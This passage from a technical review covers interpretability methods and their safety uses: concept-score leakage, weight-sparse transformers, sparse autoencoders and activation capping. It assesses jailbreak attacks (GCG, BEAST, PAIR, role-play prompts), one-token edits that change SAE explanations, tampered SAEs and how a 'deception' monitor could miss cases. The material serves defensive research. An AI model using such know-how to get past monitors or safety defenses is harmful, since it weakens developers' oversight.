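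A concept score can also respond to the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score, on models that identify birds. The score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the score for "leg color" did not depend mainly on the leg. This also happened with independent training, so the problem is separate from leaking the answer. Every photograph of a species in this data set has the same concept labels, so any sign of the species is enough to predict the wing pattern. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that concept scores can rely on the right parts of an image if the training data shows the concepts in varied combinations. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps may be the wrong tool for these models.

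### Measuring leakage and reducing it

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Its concepts-task leakage score is based on how much more information a learned concept score carries about the answer than the true concept does. In the x-ray example, if all four cases are equally common, knowing whether a patient has bone spurs provides 0 bits about severity, while the model's score provides 1 bit, enough to determine it. A second measure, interconcept leakage, applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts.

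These measures were better than earlier ones at predicting how models would respond when people corrected their concepts. Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four main causes: missing concepts, too small a λ, concept representations that can hold too much information, and a second stage whose form doesn't suit the task. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts from a local biopsy record this, so the model may learn to encode it in the score for tumor grade. A doctor could then neither check the model's reasoning nor safely correct the grade.

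One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Models with unrounded scores were still highly accurate, which could only be due to leakage, and rounding brought accuracy down to about 50%. Ten rounded scores allow only 1,024 combinations, so rounding limits how much information the scores can carry, but it doesn't give them the right meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of rounded scores for random, meaningless concepts could carry a lot of information about a digit.

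Combining rounding with independent training provides more protection. Parisini and colleagues count such models as free of leakage by definition, because the second stage is trained only on true concept labels. It therefore can't learn a code hidden in the first stage's scores. The first stage may still recognize a concept from the wrong part of the image.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a different remedy, the Minimal CBM. Ordinary training only makes the concept predictable from its internal representation, while a Minimal CBM is also trained to make the representation predictable from the concept. In the x-ray example, a patient with bone spurs may score 0.6 or 0.9, so the exact score can't be predicted from the presence of bone spurs. A model that met the new requirement would have to give all patients with bone spurs the same score, which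 would leave no room for information about cartilage.

Preventing leakage lowers accuracy when the concepts are incomplete, because the leaked information was useful. For this reason, some designs leave room for leakage. Concept Embedding Models, a popular newer type, represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score and often match the accuracy of ordinary networks. Parisini and colleagues show that leakage is the main reason they do.

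Human correction is valuable when the concepts are good and their scores carry no hidden information. In the knee study, the independently trained model had an error of 0.44 with its own ten concept scores. Its second stage had an error of 0.16 when given the true values, so a doctor who corrected all ten concepts would cut the error by almost two thirds. An ordinary network can't be corrected in a comparable way. Correction can also reveal leakage, because a model that relies on hidden information may get worse when someone corrects its concepts.

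### Prototype networks

Parisini and colleagues mention prototype networks as another design that offers some interpretability. A prototype network stores parts of training images, such as the head of a particular cardinal, and scores how similar each part of a new photograph is to them. It then adds up the scores to choose a class. The explanation it offers is that this part of the photograph looks like that part of a known cardinal.

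The network measures similarity as closeness between activations, and training adjusts that measure only to classify images correctly. If cardinals in the training photographs often sat among leaves, two patches can have almost the same activations because both show blurred leaves. A person shown the two patches might assume the network had matched the red crests. Adversarial examples show that an invisible change to an image can greatly change a network's activations, so two patches that look identical to people may also get very different similarity scores.

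The prototype constraint guarantees that the predicted class depends on the similarity scores, just as a bottleneck guarantees that the answer depends on the concept scores. But the similarity scores may not measure what a person looking at the explanation would call similarity. Someone could test this by altering one property of a patch at a time, such as its color or background, and checking which alterations change the score.

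### Weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2025) mainly constrains the weights rather than the activations. It forces most weights to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Spreading a feature over many neurons takes many connections, so a network with few connections has less room for superposition. The models also have a mild activation constraint that leaves a quarter of the activations nonzero at each location.

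The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could do it well. They froze every other component at its average activation, so that it no longer responded to the input. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The one for quotation marks had 12 components and 9 connections.

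An explanation can be small and still be wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Gao and colleagues therefore confirmed that each of their circuits could do its task with everything else frozen, and that removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

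Researchers also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. According to their analysis, the model detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far, so the average falls as the text grows. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. The analysis therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for simple ones, and it did, even when the whole network was running and not just the circuit. The analysis also correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make the model close a simple list with two brackets. A false explanation would have been unlikely to predict both mistakes.

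This is the best evidence that any of these constraints made part of a network understandable, but it covers only a few simple behaviors. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day working through each by hand. Some components had a single meaning on those tasks but not across the full training data, and some concepts were still spread over several components. Features sometimes carried information in their exact values, as the average for open brackets does, so knowing that a feature is active isn't enough to explain it. Concept scores can leak information because their exact values carry information too.

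The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way, but they hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In one early experiment, they changed a sparse model's "quote type" signal from double to single and carried that change over to an ordinary model, which became much more likely to output a single quotation mark.

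### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary networks mostly aren't hard to read, contrary to the assumption behind these constraints. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped discover some of the best-known evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. That evidence included a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

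The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". It estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Because that phrase doesn't contain "iy", someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated.

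*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to seemingly unrelated text about the Gospels and about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This figure doesn't measure how often a neuron adds one concept in one passage and an unrelated one in another.

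These results weaken the case for constraints like SoLU, which add complexity to obtain something that ordinary training may largely provide. The 35% that Elhage and colleagues found in ordinary models also looks low by comparison, although the models and the standards for judging a neuron both differed. Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how far down the range of activations one looks. Weak activations occur on more varied text, and features in the SoLU models seemed to be hidden in this range.

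Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) addressed that concern in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a model that sends each piece of text to a few specialized groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%, so most of what those neurons do depends on their strongest activations. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, from which a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text that almost fits the description.

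A 2.9% rise in loss is large enough to matter. In the SoLU experiments, a change of about 0.01 in the loss was equivalent to changing the model's size by roughly 5%. If a model's loss is 2, a 2.9% rise is 0.058, which by that rough conversion is like making the model a quarter smaller. The weak activations therefore contribute to the model's performance, even if each one contributes little.

The result also varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each piece of text and the largest 21.5%. Because the largest model has far more neurons, it still had to keep about 286,000, compared with about 14,000 for the smallest. Each neuron might be readable, but nobody can follow 286,000 at once. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim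 that 90% of poles have one job.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Linsefors doesn't expect it in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, a constraint on neurons such as SoLU targets the wrong part of the model, and readable neurons would still exchange information through a channel that is hard to read.

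Readable neurons are already useful. In a second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text without any training examples. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than a classifier trained for the purpose.

Even if the 90% figure holds up, it is an average that ordinary training does not enforce. In a network with a million neurons, 2% to 4% of the poles would be 40,000 to 80,000 that nobody can explain, and a behavior that developers most want to find could depend on them. The figure also comes from models that were not trained to look readable. Rewarding models for having easily labeled neurons would create the same pressure that made strong activations a poor guide in the SoLU experiments.

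## Sparse autoencoders inside language models: stable explanations and claimed robustness

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. SoLU and concept bottlenecks change the model to make it readable, but an SAE is trained on the activations of a finished model and doesn't change its weights. Researchers mostly use SAEs to read activations, but in 2026 two groups also used them to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

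### k-winners-take-all over a learned dictionary

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Their SAE takes a list of activations x and computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), then x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The encoder W_enc gives every entry in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result is z, and researchers call the numbers in it latents. The decoder W_dec adds up the directions of the entries that TopK kept. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. The largest of these SAEs had 16 million latents.

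TopK is the same function as k-WTA, but it selects among dictionary entries instead of the network's own units. The result does not affect the language model unless someone replaces x with x̂.

Earlier SAEs used ReLU instead of TopK and encouraged sparsity with a penalty. They minimized

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the latents),

where λ sets how much sparsity matters. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) describes another common choice, JumpReLU, which keeps a value that is above a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. With a threshold of 1, an input of 0.99 gives 0 and an input of 1.01 gives 1.01. The method in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) picks the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs during training, then switches to a fixed JumpReLU threshold when the SAE is in use. All three of these rules jump,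 as k-WTA does, but plain ReLU doesn't.

A TopK SAE guarantees that at most k latents are active, but it doesn't guarantee the intended property, that each latent stands for one concept people can name. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could have k = 1 and still reconstruct every activation perfectly by reserving a separate latent for each possible activation. Its latents would explain nothing, even though it would be as sparse and accurate as possible.

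Feature labels are another weak point. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" was too broad, but it scored well on an automated test because the test rewarded labels that covered everything the feature responded to and did little to penalize those that covered too much.

### Feature absorption

Training can also meet a sparsity target by making the latents less clean. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens when one feature implies another. For example, a feature for the word "short" implies a feature for words that start with S.

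Suppose p and c are perpendicular directions of length 1. Every word that starts with S adds p to the activations, and "short" adds p + c. A readable SAE would have p and c in its dictionary. Training may find p and (p + c)/√2 instead:

| Dictionary directions | Latent 1 on "short" | Latent 2 on "short" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct "short" exactly, and in both, latent 1 has a value of 1 on other words that start with S. The version in the bottom row has a smaller penalty, so training pushes the SAE toward it. In that version, latent 1 means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'", because latent 2 has absorbed the "starts with S" part of "short". A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but the bottom version still frees one of its k places for another feature.

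Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a setup like this and reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean latent for each. When feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present.

They then found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, an open language model. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent pointed only about a fifth as strongly in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent did, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting the "short" latent to zero affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than doing the same to any other latent.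 When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the model was using the absorbed information.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had released. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE didn't solve the problem. Very sparse SAEs tended to have latents that were usually right when active but missed many cases, and less sparse ones had the opposite problem. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same activations with the right answers.

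The missed cases can be hard to notice. Someone who checked a sample of the S latent's activations would see only words that start with S, and would have no reason to look at "short". A latent labeled "deception" could have similar gaps, and a monitor that relied on it would miss those cases even if nobody was trying to evade it.

### Changing the explanation with one token

An explanation should also stay roughly the same when the text hardly changes. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B with JumpReLU SAEs and on Llama3-8B with a TopK SAE. They used four sets of short texts: harmful and harmless prompts, business and sports headlines, positive and negative sentences, and passages about the arts and the sciences. For each model, SAE and data set, they chose 200 pairs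 of unrelated texts. They limited each change to replacing or adding one token (usually a word or part of a word).

Their main measure is the overlap between the most active latents of two texts:

overlap = (number of latents in both top-k lists) / k.

If two lists of 100 latents share 25, their overlap is 25%. Changing one token reduced a text's overlap with its original version to roughly 20% to 30%. In separate tests, one token nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text. Li and colleagues also tried to switch selected latents on or off. They succeeded with more than 60% of them, and with about 90% when switching them off. They consistently failed to switch on the latents with the lowest values, probably because many of those never activate on any text.

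Ordinary rewording had a milder effect. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap with the original was 66% to 73%, and none of the selected latents switched on or off. The latents selected for the switching-off test were the most active ones for each text. An explanation based on the few strongest latents may therefore survive harmless edits, even though the full list changes by about a third.

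Li and colleagues conclude that the SAE's output changed while the language model's activations were largely unaffected. For each data set, they trained a linear probe on those activations to detect a broad concept, such as whether a prompt was harmful. After the one-token changes, the share of texts in which the probe missed the concept rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The language model's summaries of the altered texts also rarely mentioned the new token.

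This is good evidence that the broad concept survived, but it doesn't show that the activations barely moved. The probe reads a single direction in the activation space, which has 3,584 dimensions in Gemma2-9B. The SAE's only input is the activations, so they must have changed at least a little for the latents to change. A small movement may have crossed many thresholds at once, as in k-WTA. Or the activations may have moved a long way in directions the probe doesn't read, in which case the latents correctly reflected a change. Comparing how far the activations moved with how far a synonym moves them would help separate these explanations.

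The probe was also tested under easier conditions than the SAE, because the researchers chose the altered tokens to change the SAE's latents rather than to fool the probe. The study therefore doesn't show that probes make more robust monitors than SAEs.

The short texts make the results harder to apply to long prompts. One token can be a fifth of a headline, so editing it may properly change what the headline is about. Li and colleagues assume that meaning changes in proportion to the number of edited tokens, but adding one "not" can reverse the meaning. They also read the SAE only at the last position, after a short instruction asking what the text was about, whereas a monitor could read every position.

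Other choices probably make the SAEs look more stable than they are. The reported figures average over every position in the text, while an attacker would choose the position where the attack works best. All the experiments also had to fit on a single graphics processor, which limited the search for attacks, and a more thorough search could only find larger changes.

### Putting the SAE in the model's path

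An SAE that only reads activations can mislead people but can't affect the model's answers. But once developers insert it into the model, later layers depend on its output. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who distributes a tampered SAE can use it to change the behavior of an otherwise untouched language model.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026), Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal proposed inserting untampered SAEs into a model as a defense. They pass one layer's activations through an SAE that someone else has already trained and give the reconstruction x̂ to the rest of the model, whose weights stay the same. They suggest that this forces an attack through a bottleneck, because only what the dictionary can express with a few latents reaches the later layers.

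There is some theory behind the idea that sparsity helps. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, studied image classifiers that first compress their input with a fixed table of weights W. If a linear classifier with weights u then decides between two answers, the certified radius under an L-infinity limit is

|score| / (sum of the absolute values in Wᵀu).

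If W has more zeros, the sum tends to be smaller and the radius larger. That sparsity is in fixed weights, whereas an SAE's decoder normally has few zeros, and the SAE's sparsity comes from choosing different latents for different inputs. Many transformer layers also follow the SAE, so the certificate doesn't carry over.

Saiyed and colleagues tested six open models with about 218 harmful requests each. Their two main attacks, GCG and BEAST, search for text that makes the model comply when added to the end of a request. Only GCG uses gradients. Inserting the SAE cut GCG's median success rate across the six models from 55.0% to 19.05%, and BEAST's from 19.35% to 9.7%. The GCG results for individual models in the appendix give slightly different medians, 53.2% and 20.0%.

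The size of the drop also depends on how the answers are judged. On 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts, adding the SAE lowered the average success rate from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one automatic judge and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another. A third measure, which only checks for refusal phrases, put the rate at about 96% without the SAE and 97% with it.

Inserting an SAE also changes how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. Without any added text, the average success rate of harmful requests fell from 30.9% to 16.0%, although on LLaMA 8B it rose from 18.8% to 26.1%. The average may have fallen partly because the models refuse more often and partly because the SAE damages them, since a damaged model gives fewer useful answers of any kind. When Gao and colleagues inserted their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, its loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.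 Saiyed and colleagues judge side effects mainly by the success rate of harmful requests with no added text, which is a poor measure of ordinary abilities.

### Is it gradient masking?

Saiyed and colleagues rule out gradient masking because their attack computes gradients through the SAE. But an attacker can also compute gradients through a k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) network, and those gradients are still a poor guide for the attack.

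An SAE gives at least two reasons to suspect the same problem. First, a latent that is switched off has a gradient of zero, so the gradient contains no information about what would happen if it switched on. In one SAE that Saiyed and colleagues used for Gemma-2 9B, only about 68 of some 16,000 latents are active at a time, so more than 99% are off. Second, the SAEs may have jumps that the gradient doesn't reflect. Saiyed and colleagues describe their SAEs as using plain ReLU, but their three Gemma models use SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection, which Li and colleagues describe as JumpReLU SAEs. Unless Saiyed and colleagues replaced the activation function, each latent's value jumps at its threshold.

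The best argument that the SAE makes models more robust is the result for BEAST, an attack that doesn't use gradients. If the SAE only hid gradients, BEAST's success rate should have stayed the same, but it fell by half. However, BEAST barely worked on the undefended models. It did better than adding no text on only one of the six, LLaMA 70B, and there only by 22.5% to 21.6%. On Mistral 7B it lowered the success rate from 48.6% to 26.0%. Inserting the SAE also cut the success rate without any added text by about half, so BEAST's decline may have little to do with how hard it is to search for attacks on the defended model.

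The GCG results for each model are more informative. A transferred attack here is one built on the undefended version of the same model.

| Model | Undefended, direct attack | With SAE, no added text | With SAE, transferred attack | With SAE, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
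| LLaMA 8B | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| LLaMA 70B | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

On the three Gemma models, the direct attack did best, as it should, so its gradients were useful to some extent. On both LLaMA models, it did worse than the transferred attack and worse than leaving the request unchanged. An attacker with full access to the defended model could always use either of those alternatives, so the direct attack must have missed successes that were available. Taking the highest of the three figures for each defended model raises the median from 20.0% to 25.0%. That is still less than half the undefended figure, but it is only a lower bound on what a competent attacker could achieve.

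Saiyed and colleagues also measured how the gradient changed during the attack. On LLaMA 8B, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients rose from 0.50 to 0.80, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The final attack loss rose from 0.82 to 1.08, so the attack ended further from its goal. Gemma 9B showed the same pattern. These figures suggest that the gradients kept pointing the search in similar directions while it made little progress. That could happen because no better attack exists or because the gradients don't lead to one. The paper's explanation is that the SAE makes it "harder for gradient-based methods to discover effective adversarial suffixes", which is very close to a definition of gradient masking.

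The evidence on sparsity comes from transferred attacks. On Gemma-2 9B, these succeeded 0.9% of the time with an average of 11 active latents, and the rate rose steadily to 21.2% with 310. Saiyed and colleagues call this a dose–response relationship. But a sparser SAE usually reconstructs the activations less accurately, so it changes the model more. An attack tuned to the original model should therefore work less well whether or not the new model is more robust. Which SAE is used also matters a lot. On LLaMA 8B, transferred attacks succeeded 22.5% of the time with one SAE and between 0.5% and 2.3% of the time with others from a different collection, all at the same layer.

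To check whether more computation would overcome the defense, they ran GCG for 1,500 steps instead of 500, on 50 prompts and two models. When they transferred attacks from the undefended model to the one with the SAE, the longer runs did no better. The success rate fell from 10% to 4% on Gemma, a difference of three prompts, and stayed at 34% on LLaMA. But an attacker who knows about the SAE would run the longer search on the defended model itself, and neither the main text nor the appendix reports the success rate for that attack.

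The reported figures suggest that 500 steps were too few. For attacks built on the defended LLaMA and tested on the undefended version, extra steps beyond 500 raised the success rate from 24% to 64%. The most important missing figure is how much the extra steps improved the attacks against the defended model, if at all.

### What would settle it

The early evidence for k-WTA looked similar, but the network turned out to have almost no robustness. Gradient attacks had succeeded less often, as had a gradient-free attack with a small budget. Attacks from ordinary networks had transferred poorly, and greater sparsity had helped up to a point.

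The resemblance to k-WTA doesn't prove that SAE insertion will fail in the same way. Averaging gradients worked against k-WTA because they changed abruptly between neighboring points. Gradients through the SAE instead became more alike from step to step, so an attack designed for k-WTA may be the wrong one to use against SAE insertion.

A trained SAE's output closely matches its input, so a tester using BPDA could also get around the problem by treating the SAE as the identity function when computing the gradient. The gradient would then include information about directions that the inactive latents block.

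The deciding test would be to run such an attack on the defended models themselves, with enough steps and restarts that its success rate stops rising. Starting from the best transferred text would avoid the poor results seen on LLaMA. If the success rate climbed back to around 50%, most of the reported protection would have been gradient masking. If it leveled off near 25%, and a gradient-free attack that clearly worked on the undefended models did no better, the SAE would have made these models harder to jailbreak in practice.

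A check that takes less compute could come first. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, screened adversarially trained versions of GPT-2 Small by perturbing their token embeddings, which lets PGD work as it does on images. Elimadi accepted a model only if a ten-step attack and a one-step attack reached almost the same loss, and four of six models passed. A large gap would show that one-step results can't be trusted, but a small gap is weaker evidence, because both attacks may fail for the same reason. For SAE insertion, it would be more useful to compare gradients computed through the SAE with gradients computed using BPDA.

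Even a drop in attack success that survived these tests might not be due to sparsity. Testers could check by replacing the SAE with random noise as large as its reconstruction error and running the same attacks. If the success rate fell just as far, disturbing the activations would be enough to explain the drop, and the dictionary would be adding no protection.

### Steering with an SAE instead of passing through it

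Two months earlier, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) proposed a defense that uses an SAE very differently, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. They compare the latents for a harmful request on its own with those for the same words inside a jailbreak prompt. They use a statistical test to find latents that shift consistently, and the defense pushes those latents back by the average shift.

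The defense also adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Because the push is the same for every input and the decoder only adds up directions, the whole operation reduces to

h̃ = h + v,

where h is the original list of activations and v is a fixed list of numbers that developers can compute in advance. Nothing has to pass through the SAE when the model runs, so there is no bottleneck and no constraint on the activations. Adding a constant doesn't block gradients or create jumps either, so the kinds of masking that an inserted SAE might cause can't explain the results.

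Assogba and colleagues tested four models against twelve fixed types of jailbreak, seven of which they had not used to choose the latents. They also used PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites a prompt up to twenty times, adapting to the target's answers. PAIR isn't designed for this defense, however, and uses no gradients. They did not report a gradient attack, although the defense's simple form would make one easy to run.

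Their safety score is 1 minus the average harmfulness that two automatic graders assign to the answers. Under PAIR, the score for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.173 to 0.320 when they let knowledge, instruction following and fluency each fall by up to 0.10. Allowing a fall of 0.25 raised it to 0.667. The same kind of steering without an SAE reached only 0.183 at either limit, so the SAE helped find a better direction. Gemma 9B improved much less, from 0.194 to 0.252 at the first limit and 0.341 at the second.

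At the stricter limit, a standard moderation filter did better than the SAE defense under PAIR on all four models. On Gemma 9B, the filter scored 0.385 when checking prompts and 0.431 when checking answers. Applying the SAE defense more strongly raised safety scores to nearly 0.99, but by then the models had lost much of their usefulness.

Assogba and colleagues also compared 13 Gemma Scope SAEs and found no steady relationship between sparsity and the balance of safety and usefulness. This doesn't contradict the trend that Saiyed and colleagues reported, because a fixed push doesn't limit what gets through. The result suggests that sparsity matters here mainly for finding useful directions. Those directions were also hard to interpret. The 25 highest-ranked latents for Llama included one whose published label mentions health-conscious beverages and another labeled as Java code for input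 and output.

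## Holding activations in a range to control behavior

Assogba and colleagues' steering defense adds the same list of numbers to a model's activations for every input. Activation capping adds only enough to bring the activations back into a chosen range, and adds nothing if they are already in it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) proposed capping in *The Assistant Axis* to keep language models in their usual character as a helpful assistant. Models can slip into other characters when a user asks them to or as a conversation develops, and some of those characters give harmful answers.

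### Finding the direction

Lu and colleagues studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant and editor to ghost and trickster. In each role, the model answered 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. The models also answered these questions as themselves. Another model checked whether each answer fitted its role, and Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the answers that did.

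At each layer, the Assistant Axis is

v = (average activations as the Assistant) − (average activations across the roles).

If we rescale v to length 1, the projection h·v measures how far a list of activations h lies toward the Assistant end. As a check, Lu and colleagues also computed the direction along which the roles differ most from one another, without using the Assistant's answers. At the middle layer, that direction's cosine similarity to v was above 0.71 in all three models.

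Position on the axis is loosely related to harmful behavior. Lu and colleagues opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of role and question, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The first answer's projection onto the axis correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Answers near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Farther away, the role mattered a lot. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

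### What the rule guarantees

Capping replaces a layer's activations h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where τ is the threshold. Suppose τ is 5 and the projection is 2. The minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the rule adds 3v. Because v has length 1, the projection rises by 3, to exactly 5. If the projection had been 7, the minimum would have been 0 and nothing would have changed. Despite the name, τ is a floor rather than a ceiling.

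The rule guarantees that the projection at that layer is at least τ for every input, apart from rounding error, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the model's output. A layer's activations have thousands of dimensions, all of which later layers use, and the rule controls only one. For example, with two dimensions, v = (1, 0) and τ = 5, the rule changes (2, 9) to (5, 9) and (2, −9) to (5, −9). If the second number determines whether the answer is harmful, capping doesn't change whether it is harmful. Any layers after the last capped one can also lower the projection again.

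Unlike k-WTA, the rule has no jumps. It moves the activations to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint, which never pushes two lists of activations farther apart, so it is 1-Lipschitz, like GroupSort. This doesn't give a certificate, because the rest of the transformer has no useful Lipschitz bound and nobody has a formula that determines whether an answer is harmful.

### The test on 1,100 prompts

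Capping one layer had little useful effect, so Lu and colleagues capped several adjacent layers at every token. They tried different depths, numbers of layers and four thresholds, looking for settings that reduced harmful answers without making the model less capable. They chose layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. In both models they set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the recorded projections, which is about where the average Assistant answer falls.

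Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the study, calls capping a "light-touch intervention" that leaves most behavior untouched. But a large share of the Assistant's ordinary answers probably fall below a floor set near its average, so capping must often change those too. The capability tests are the way to check whether those changes do any harm.

The main test used 1,100 prompts covering 44 categories of harm. Each prompt contained an instruction to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request, followed by a question. Without a defense, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts. When the models got the questions without the character, the rate was 0.5% to 4.5%. An automatic judge scored the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

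The paper reports that capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with results for Qwen and Llama only. Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Performance held up on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. After a 60% cut from a rate between 65.3% and 88.5%, a capped model would still answer 26% to 35% of these prompts harmfully. That is many times the rate for the same questions asked without a character.

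Lu and colleagues seem to have chosen the settings on the same prompts they used to report the result, since they describe no separate set. This tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is, but probably not by much. With 1,100 prompts, a measured rate of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so even the best of a hundred settings would gain only a few points by chance. A bigger limitation is that every prompt works by assigning a character, which is what the axis was built to measure. The result is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks that leave the model in its usual role.

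Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that none of their models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning. They think the Assistant's character probably doesn't correspond to a single direction, and they expect that some of it is stored in the weights without showing up in the activations.

### Ordinary conversations and determined opponents

Developers might use capping to steady a model in ordinary conversations or to resist someone who is trying to make it misbehave. A developer could test the first use by comparing how often the model gives harmful answers with and without the cap in a representative sample of conversations. That average would be informative because nobody in an ordinary conversation is searching for inputs on which the cap fails. An opponent does search for them, so an average over prompts written in advance is weak evidence for the second use, which needs an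 adaptive test where the tester keeps revising prompts to get past the cap.

The evidence that ordinary conversations cause drift is fairly good. Lu and colleagues had three frontier models play users in thousands of conversations. Coding and writing kept the tested models close to the Assistant persona, while emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away. A model's position depended mainly on the latest user message, not on its position one turn earlier. Anthropic considers this kind of drift perhaps more concerning than deliberate jailbreaks, because the people it affects may be vulnerable and haven't asked for harmful answers.

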